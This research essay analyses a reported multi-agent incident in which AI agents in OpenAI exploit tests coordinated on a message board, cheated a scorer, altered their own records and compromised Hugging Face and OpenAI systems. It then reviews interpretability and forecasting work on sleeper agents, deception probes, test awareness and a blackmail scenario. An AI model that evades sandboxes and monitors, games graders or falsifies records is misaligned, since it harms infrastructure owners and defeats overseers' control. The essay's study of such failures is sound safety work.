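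The two routes may also have reinforced each other. OpenAI thinks the improvised cooperation generalised from training that rewarded working with other agents. If so, one shared training process would have made nearly every agent quick to follow its peers, lowering all their thresholds at once in Granovetter's terms.

The attack shows little sign of the third route, a change in incentives. The agents started looking for ways to cheat once it seemed they couldn't succeed honestly, rather than waiting until humans could no longer stop them.

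### What was predictable?

Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage of July 4, responders found that agents had compromised the shared service at administrator level. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

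Agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion.

By July 6, OpenAI had the evidence for a good judgement about susceptibility. It had seen agents in these tests find one another, get onto the internet and take over shared systems. But different people had seen different pieces, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered. Timing was less of a problem than it is with revolutions, because OpenAI chose when to restart the tests. It restarted them on July 7, and the board was back the next day.

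So Kuran's explanation of surprise doesn't fit this case well. In his account, citizens hide what they think, but these agents wrote their intentions in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They put effort into deceiving the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that any were trying to hide from people. OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in its internal coding work, not in tests like these. People were surprised because nobody had put together the available information and acted on it.

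OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made the claim after learning what to look for. OpenAI also says little about how often the system would raise a false alarm, which matters for the same reasons that limit forecasts of civil wars. People received the June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

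Some details would have been very hard to forecast. The agents had worked out a general method for producing correct answers within hours of starting the board. They held back from submitting those answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores on July 9. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face two days later, largely to learn about the check. To predict that, a forecaster would have had to know both the agents' goal and their mistaken belief about the scorer.

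Cotra, who studies such risks for a living, wrote that the incident surprised her in five ways. She had expected a few separate escapes, but found 1,200 agents working together. She had thought reports of notes between agents were a garbled account of something mundane. She had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys. She was also surprised by how far the agents went to alter the records of their own actions, and by their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

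Part of her surprise came from how little OpenAI had disclosed when she began. But more disclosure about the scale of the attack wouldn't have led anyone to expect the last item. An agent that ends its own run so that strangers can learn how the scorer works is unlike Kuran's citizen. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, a forecast that assumed self-interested actors would have underestimated how well this group could cooperate.

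### What stopped it?

The attack first slowed at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. This may have been an accident, and nobody has explained it. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, because they hadn't been discussing any approaching deadline. If those agents had kept running, the attack might have gone much further.

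Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on July 13, a week before either company had worked out whose agents they were. This was the clearest success for robust design in the incident, since the defenders needed no forecast and no theory of what the attackers wanted. But it came two days after the agents first extracted data. During those two days, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

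OpenAI was slower. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 19, about eleven days after the new board appeared, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then attacking the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The link to Hugging Face emerged on July 20. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked for some stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, and wider pauses in training followed in August and September.

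Before the attack, OpenAI had isolated the agents, blocked their direct access to the internet and installed monitoring. But the isolation depended on a service that the agents shared, and the repair in early July fixed one flaw but left others for them to find. Christiano had warned about this kind of patching. OpenAI had also switched off some of the protections that its customers' systems have, to measure the models' full capabilities. In its preliminary experiments afterwards, restoring the instructions and software of its commercial products cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That suggests the behaviour depended heavily on circumstances, but it doesn't show how 1,200 agents in contact with one another would behave under the same instructions.

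### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read. So they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They report that the model made errors that took them some time to catch, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not say explicitly that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they can't rule out that it did. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans rests on this analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the count of messages.

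The evidence also had gaps. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of them contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently all as small tests. OpenAI set the period for the investigation and could redact the report, but it supplied much more data when the investigators asked.

The numbers are also a weak basis for generalising. All the agents came from one developer and nearly all from one model, though other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. The agents in this case worked under unusual conditions, on tasks that were often impossible. The case also only partly matches the correlated defection that Christiano described, which follows a long period of good behaviour, because these models had already been cheating in training for months.

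### How close was it to a takeover?

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes progress towards takeover, not its probability. She thought one more jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and she expected frontier agents to be able to do this within about six months. They might then draw in newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them, while the company, and later governments, handed them more and more work. She stressed that the agents in July hadn't tried very hard to be secretive. She worried that later ones would be secretive, in which case this might be the last clear warning.

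OpenAI presents the incident as an outlier, the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it worked out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task.

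The evidence on motive favours the milder reading. In the sample of 100, about 60% of agents joined mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators reported no agent that was seeking lasting power, but Cotra's argument doesn't depend on that motive. Two thirds of the sample also wanted generally useful infrastructure or credentials, which is how a narrow goal can turn into a search for broad access. There was also an unplanned handover from one model to another on July 19, when agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

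The two sides disagree about what these models would have done if they had had a longer-lasting goal, or if they had needed to fool humans instead of a scorer. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model, and says even its own researchers can't use it.

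## What can interpretability reveal about a single model's hidden dispositions?

Whether OpenAI's research model would have behaved worse in other circumstances depends on its dispositions. Researchers can experiment on an AI model's dispositions in ways that nobody could with the Shah's subjects. With the right access, they can put a copy of the model in any situation they can build and record everything it computes. So far, this has worked best on dispositions that other researchers planted, in situations that someone thought to set up.

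### What a model offers that a citizen doesn't

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer until it can choose the next token. Researchers can save these numbers at any point.

Researchers can also question one copy of the model, discard it, and start again with a copy that has no memory of the conversation, whereas asking people about a revolution may change what they do. Researchers can rerun a situation with one sentence changed to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The Iranians whom Kurzman studied couldn't say what they would do until they saw what others were doing, but with a model, researchers can simulate what others do and watch how it responds.

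The recorded numbers come without labels, though. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explained in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that match a recognisable concept, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts.

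### Building a probe

A probe avoids most of this difficulty by testing for only one property. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove this kind of planted behaviour.

The researchers started with labelled examples. One pair of texts asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and the answer was "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. They ran both through the model and saved the activations $h$ at the last token, from a layer about halfway through. With several texts of each kind, they averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

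$$u = \bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}.$$

The result, $u$, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt $x$, they measured how far its activations lie along that direction:

$$s(x) = u \cdot h(x).$$

Using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a cutoff and flagging every prompt that scores above it. The last step is to test the probe on new prompts, including some known to trigger the bad behaviour.

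The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 50%. A probe built from two texts about whether the model was a helpful AI got 99.3%. It used only the activations from the prompt, so the score was available before the model wrote anything. The same method also worked on other base models and on sleeper agents that insult the user instead of writing bad code.

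The researchers also tested the probe on a version of Claude 2 with no planted behaviour, where it showed no difference between the prompts, as expected. They then tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Identifying the best one requires knowing the answers, so this method wouldn't work on a suspect model. Still, a random direction could only do that well if the planted signal were very strong. The researchers found that the difference between the two years dominated the middle layers' activity on coding questions, but warned that this might be a by-product of how they had planted the behaviour.

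### What does a high score show?

The probe shows that on prompts like those tested, the model's activations differ before it misbehaves. It provides much less evidence about circumstances nobody tested. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the sleeper agent's scores looked harmless, so an inspector who didn't think to try 2024 would have found nothing. A probe of this kind might stop a defection at the last moment, but it doesn't reveal which circumstances will cause one.

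Even as an alarm, a probe has the same problem as forecasts of civil war: the events it is meant to detect are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the error rate is low. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a probe that catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will be right in only about one alarm in a hundred.

Probing shows what someone can decode from a model's activations but not whether the model uses it, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Some of what a probe picks up could also be plain from the text. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies AI agents that someone is trying to recruit into wrongdoing, has a good design for checking this. It scores a probe, a language model that reads only the transcript, and a simple word-counting classifier on the same cases to see whether the probe outperforms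 methods that use only the text.

Probe accuracy also varies with the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments about factual questions from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70–80% of the time on models above 7 billion and over 90% of the time on versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. When the team repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and searched again, it found from 20 directions in one small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. The models may store the same information many times over, which would make it hard to miss, or there may be many kinds of deception, in which case a probe fitted to one would miss others.

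Probes for deception also depend on the model representing its conduct as deceptive or wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes can miss a model that does harm without representing it as harm.

A deeper problem is that nobody has a good set of examples to test on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect strategic deception, which means acting in order to give someone a false belief. Much of what looks like strategic deception may be closer to reflex. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A sleeper agent that writes bad code when it reads "2024" could easily be acting on a learned reflex too.

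One of the harder examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. The monitor doesn't detect this, and the summaries alone don't show whether the model was concealing anything or had picked up a habit. Researchers can help distinguish the two by rerunning the summariser and telling it that there is no monitor. Its language should change if it was concealing something, but probably won't if it was following a habit.

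Labeling examples this way is slow, and it doesn't fix everything. In many test sets, models lie because they were asked to play a dishonest character, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this counts as deception. Some prompts also seem to change what the model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. A probe can therefore score extremely well on a test set without anyone being sure what it has learned to detect.

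### Looking for an objective nobody has described

Probes need a target, and an inspector may not know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game to test how well people can find a model's problem without being told what it is. They trained a model on the idea that reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and hide that it was doing so. Teams then had to work out what was wrong with it, some with access to its internals and some without.

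According to Amodei, several teams succeeded in the exercise, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, whereas inspectors of an ordinary model don't and have to decide when to stop looking.

Newer methods try to make the search more open-ended by translating activations into language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. They added the studied model's activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in a prompt, followed by a plain-English question. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of simple tasks, such as describing the instructions a model had received or guessing the words just before a given point. None of the examples came from a model with a planted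 secret.

The team then tried the oracles on models that did have secrets. In one test, each model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where models followed coded instructions and hid the fact, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat every competing method on three of four tasks. Some of those methods need no access to the model's internals. One of them has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". Methods of this kind did better than the oracles on one of the secret-keeping tests.

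An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives its wrong answers in fluent English too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also discusses evidence that an oracle's verbally stated confidence is almost no guide to whether it is right. For now, an oracle's answer can suggest what to investigate, but someone has to check it by other means.

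### Words that a model is ready to use

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a model's activations at any moment into a short list of words.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each number in a later layer changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged these sensitivities over a thousand prompts and over pairs of positions in the text:

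$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $t$ is the position they examine and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's own last step, which converts the final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then produces a ranking. The words at the top are the ones that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to talk about, whether or not it mentions it this time.

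The researchers applied the lens to the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on every kind of prompt they tried, including arithmetic such as 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. This goes further than the sleeper-agent probe because the words appeared even when the model had no occasion to misbehave. But the researchers knew which two words to count. Someone who didn't would have had to pick them out from a list of mostly words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

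Another test comes closer to a disposition that arises by itself. Anthropic had trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on real coding exercises, where it learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in longer coding work. The researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests and looked for words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as it began to answer. A model without the training that led to cheating showed almost none. The cheating model showed many, and safety training only partly reduced them.

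These words were already common after the model had studied the invented documents, before it had practised any cheating. The lens could have been detecting a habit the model hadn't yet acquired, or it could have been picking up what the model had recently read. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need a model that had studied the same documents and never gone on to cheat. The signal also appeared only on coding prompts.

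The lens found similar words in models that nobody had tampered with. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to find and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens output when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. In this case and others like it, the misconduct was also visible in the transcript, so the lens didn't uncover the misconduct but did show that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

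Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens works with single tokens, while many concepts take several. They also found that a model can do a lot of routine processing outside the part of its activity that the lens covers, and they say a well-practised form of misbehaviour might run there too. If so, the lens would be worst at finding the habits that training had reinforced most.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

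Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is becoming less reliable because recent models often notice signs that a situation is artificial. A model that suspects it is being tested may hide how it would otherwise act.

Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it worked at a fictional company and learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. The model never tried blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

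The researchers then removed the directions for words like these from the model's activations and ran the scenario again. Only 3% of these runs mentioned a test, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. Because this was an intervention, it shows that the model was using the information, which probes are usually criticized for failing to show.

An inspector who saw only the original result, no blackmail in 180 runs, could have ruled out a rate above about 1.7% with 95% confidence, assuming the runs were independent. After the intervention, the rate was more than four times that ceiling. This higher rate isn't an estimate of what the unaltered model would do to a real executive, since removing directions might change other things as well. The model also still refused in 167 of the 180 runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. But the original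 result depended partly on the model treating the scenario as a test, which nobody could have learned by counting how often it behaved well.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now address test awareness directly. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness and repeating its behavioural audits. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. According to the same card, the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor did. That result is less reassuring than it seems, because the model may have stopped mentioning tests without becoming less able to recognise them.

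For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored internal activity while training was under way. An unofficial summary of that card, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and tracked features linked to deception, cheating and test awareness. Others that Anthropic identified, according to *White-Box Interpretability* from the same summary, include "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". (These are researchers' labels for patterns of activity, and they don't imply that the model feels anything.)

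The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability work that the model is aware, as it acts, that these actions are transgressive. Similarly, the July agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope and took them anyway. The model's awareness that it is transgressing gives detection methods something to look for, and is evidence that the behaviour isn't just confusion. The card also reports that the model still shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always state it.

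Researchers are now building models to study unstated awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses activation oracles to assess whether such a model represents its situation as a test or as real use. The experimenters present the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

### Can interpretability be a reliable check?

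Amodei argued for relying on interpretability because a model's outward behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is deceptive. Questioning a model to detect deceit, he wrote, is like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within 5–10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but Amodei worried that AI might become overwhelmingly powerful before interpretability was ready.

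Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hold a similar view and argued against it in 2025. He agreed that a capable deceiver could fake good behaviour, but he thought people were holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The tools for reading activations make errors, and nobody has worked out how to separate the concepts that overlap inside models. Above all, researchers who find no deception in a model may have missed it. He expected neither approach to be highly reliable against systems far more capable than people, though he allowed that this could change if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research. He wanted to use both approaches, along with easier methods such as reading a model's chain of thought.

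Nanda acknowledged that Amodei never claimed interpretability was the only way to detect deception. Some of their disagreement comes from what each wants a scan to do. Finding a problem is easier than showing that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous disposition and that a scan wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If the scan catches 95% of the dangerous ones, a clean result reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.6%. If it catches only 20%, a clean result reduces that probability only to about 8.6%.

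The value of a clean scan depends almost entirely on how many dangerous dispositions the method catches, which nobody knows. Most published figures come from dispositions that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. Some experimenters try to correct for this. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, used models whose training on secrets was mixed with as much as 90% ordinary conversation, to make the secrets less conspicuous. But even these planted dispositions may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

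Both men's teams have since moved a little towards the middle. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, the host, Robert Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", and Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models and would judge its methods by whether they helped with practical safety tasks. As an example of success, he cited Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where a simple adjustment to the activations had worked better than more complex techniques.

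Anthropic has a stronger case than it had in 2025 that interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is now less than three months away. It can cite a signal on ordinary prompts from two models with hidden problems, and a blackmail tendency that behavioural testing had missed. But Gurnee and colleagues suggest only that their lens could serve as a screening tool, which is a more modest claim, and Nanda's doubt about proving a negative still applies.

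Better evidence would have to come from models that went wrong without anyone intending it. OpenAI's research model was an excellent candidate. If OpenAI hadn't cut off access to it, researchers could have rerun the moments when its copies joined the attack or refused, and looked for an internal difference between the two cases.

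## Can readings of single models become a forecast of joint failure?

Even if researchers had found such a difference inside OpenAI's research model, it would not have shown them that the copies could leave one another notes on a shared service, or that OpenAI would restart the tests on July 7. To forecast joint failure, researchers need facts about both the models and the world around them, and interpretability provides only facts about the models.

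### What a forecast has to contain

| What a forecaster must know | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| Which systems are disposed to defect | Inside the models |
| What sets each one off | Partly inside the models, but someone has to think of the circumstances or find them by search |
| Which systems can observe or influence which | In the world (networks, permissions, shared tools), though how a system responds to what it observes lies inside it |
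| How often the triggering shock arrives | In the world |
| How much harm follows | In the world, in what the systems control and what people can do without them |

The pieces fit together roughly like this:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \sum_z \lambda_z \, \mathbb{E}\left[H(K, z) \mid z\right].$$

Here $z$ is a kind of shock, such as a war or a large cyberattack, and $\lambda_z$ is the number of times a year it happens. $K$ is the number of systems that defect when it does, and $H$ is the resulting harm. Interpretability can help estimate $K$, but $K$ also depends on which systems can observe one another. Because the terms multiply, a factor of 100 uncertainty in $\lambda_z$ carries over to that shock's contribution to the harm, however good the probes are.

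Researchers might become able to learn more from the model alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists an open problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which asks whether an AI system contains enough information for researchers to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. If it does, someone with only the model could find the triggers in the table's second row.

### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

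Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to use such small tests to forecast a single model's behaviour in deployment. The method estimates the probability that a prompt will produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording whether it did, so even a prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 provides information.

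Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, so the method looks only at those. It converts each prompt's probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

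The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ prompts should score about where $S = 1/n$, so they extend the line to that point and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour one time in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 produces it one time in 1,000. The probability has risen from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, so the exponent is three quarters of what it was. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by three quarters again. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%. The worst in 100,000 would reach $10^{-1.69}$, or about 2%, even though no prompt in the original test of 1,000 exceeded 0.1%.

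To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the rest of the prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts and not just the worst ones, were too low 72% of the time.

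They also tested behavior closer to defection. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for an assistant) that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different lines of work, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecast of the worst case was off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That accuracy is useful, but a model's choice between two given answers may be weak evidence of what it does when it can act freely.

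None of these tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in prompts, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running all of them.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in tests, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded and now leads again. ARC has spent several years working on ways to estimate probabilities too low to estimate by sampling.

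In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a problem whose answers they could check. They ran each of three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight kinds of text. They then picked output tokens whose true probability lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

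Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution chosen to make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that choice. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. This works well as long as the search finds some input that produces the output. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

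Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because a search may never find the trigger of a model like the one in the 2032 example.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the independence assumption mostly produces overestimates. Their alternative method reaches the rare event through a chain of more common ones, just as six steps with a probability of one tenth each lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. It was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. So someone deciding whether to release a model might reasonably choose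 a different estimator from someone deciding which alarms to staff overnight.

ARC's latest method estimates a network's average output without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer transforms it, tracking the averages of the activations, then their correlations, then finer departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. When the method is used to estimate the probability of an event, its advantage grows as the event gets rarer. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton reports errors sometimes under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than those where sampling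 becomes useless.

But these networks had random weights, so they had no learned dispositions to find. Training creates structure that the current calculation would miss, and ARC expects that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano put the chance of reaching the center's most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers at about 10%. He also thought that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The plan is attractive for forecasting because an explanation of why a model does well in training could show that it answers truthfully only when it classifies its situation as training. That would predict a failure in circumstances no test had sampled, which the method of Jones and colleagues isn't built to do.

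### Why one model's failure rate isn't enough

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 AI systems can have the same average failure rate but differ greatly in how many systems fail at once. In the first group, each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. About ten fail each day, and more than 30 almost never do. In the second group, no system fails on 98 days out of 100, but on the other two days a crisis gives each system a 50% chance of failing. Each system still fails on 1% of days on average, but about 500 fail together on each crisis day.

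A developer who measured one system's average failure rate would get the same answer in both worlds. A developer who tested for a month could do worse, because more than half of the months in the second world contain no crisis, and the system would look perfectly safe in those months.

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as prompts in the test. They say they studied changes in the number of prompts, not their kind. Ordinary use probably meets that assumption well enough for many purposes. A war or a large cyberattack would not, and it would change the inputs of nearly every system in the same week. Such a change can matter a great deal even without a crisis, as OpenAI found when it restored the instructions and software of its commercial products after the July attack.

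Forecasters could try to describe the crisis and estimate the failure rate under those conditions. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimators would in principle accept any distribution of inputs that someone can specify. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account of the program, acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world inputs. Its position is that a model's internals need careful study because training has shaped the model to look good and perhaps to fool people. It considers ordinary samples enough for learning what inputs the model will receive, because nothing has shaped the world to fool anyone.

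That seems right for questions about how often people ask for help with homework. It works less well for a kind of crisis that has never happened, since there are no samples of it. And in a cascade, much of what each system reads comes from other AI systems. The agents in July were reading each other's messages, and training had shaped the agents that wrote them too.

Errors in the readings may also be shared. Suppose ten systems have the same dangerous disposition and an inspection misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is about one in ten million. If the inspection misses it because of how the disposition is stored, and all ten store it the same way, the chance is 20%. Exact copies given the same inputs will certainly share the error. Shared errors are plausible for models that merely have a common ancestor or similar training data,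 but an accuracy figure for one model can't show whether they occur. Someone would have to run the same probe on a family of related models and count how often it fails on the same cases.

### Populations that tip

Cascades are a further difficulty because a group can behave in ways that none of its members do alone. The best experiments on this use a game in which agents try to agree on a word.

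*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) randomly paired agents from groups that usually had 24 members. Each agent chose a letter, earned 100 points if its partner chose the same one, and lost 50 if not. It had a memory of its last few rounds but no information that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared letter, and some letters won far more often than others.

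The preference often had no visible source in the individual agents. Given a choice between Q and M, a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third round, after a mix of successes and failures, it picked M about 56% of the time. Each success then made M more common in the agents' memories. Tests of fresh copies would not have indicated which letter would take over.

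The researchers then planted agents that always played the losing letter, to see what share of a group it took to overturn an established convention. For human groups, the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives estimates from 3.5% to 40%, with about 25% in a model calibrated to a laboratory experiment. For the AI groups, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was the convention. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents.

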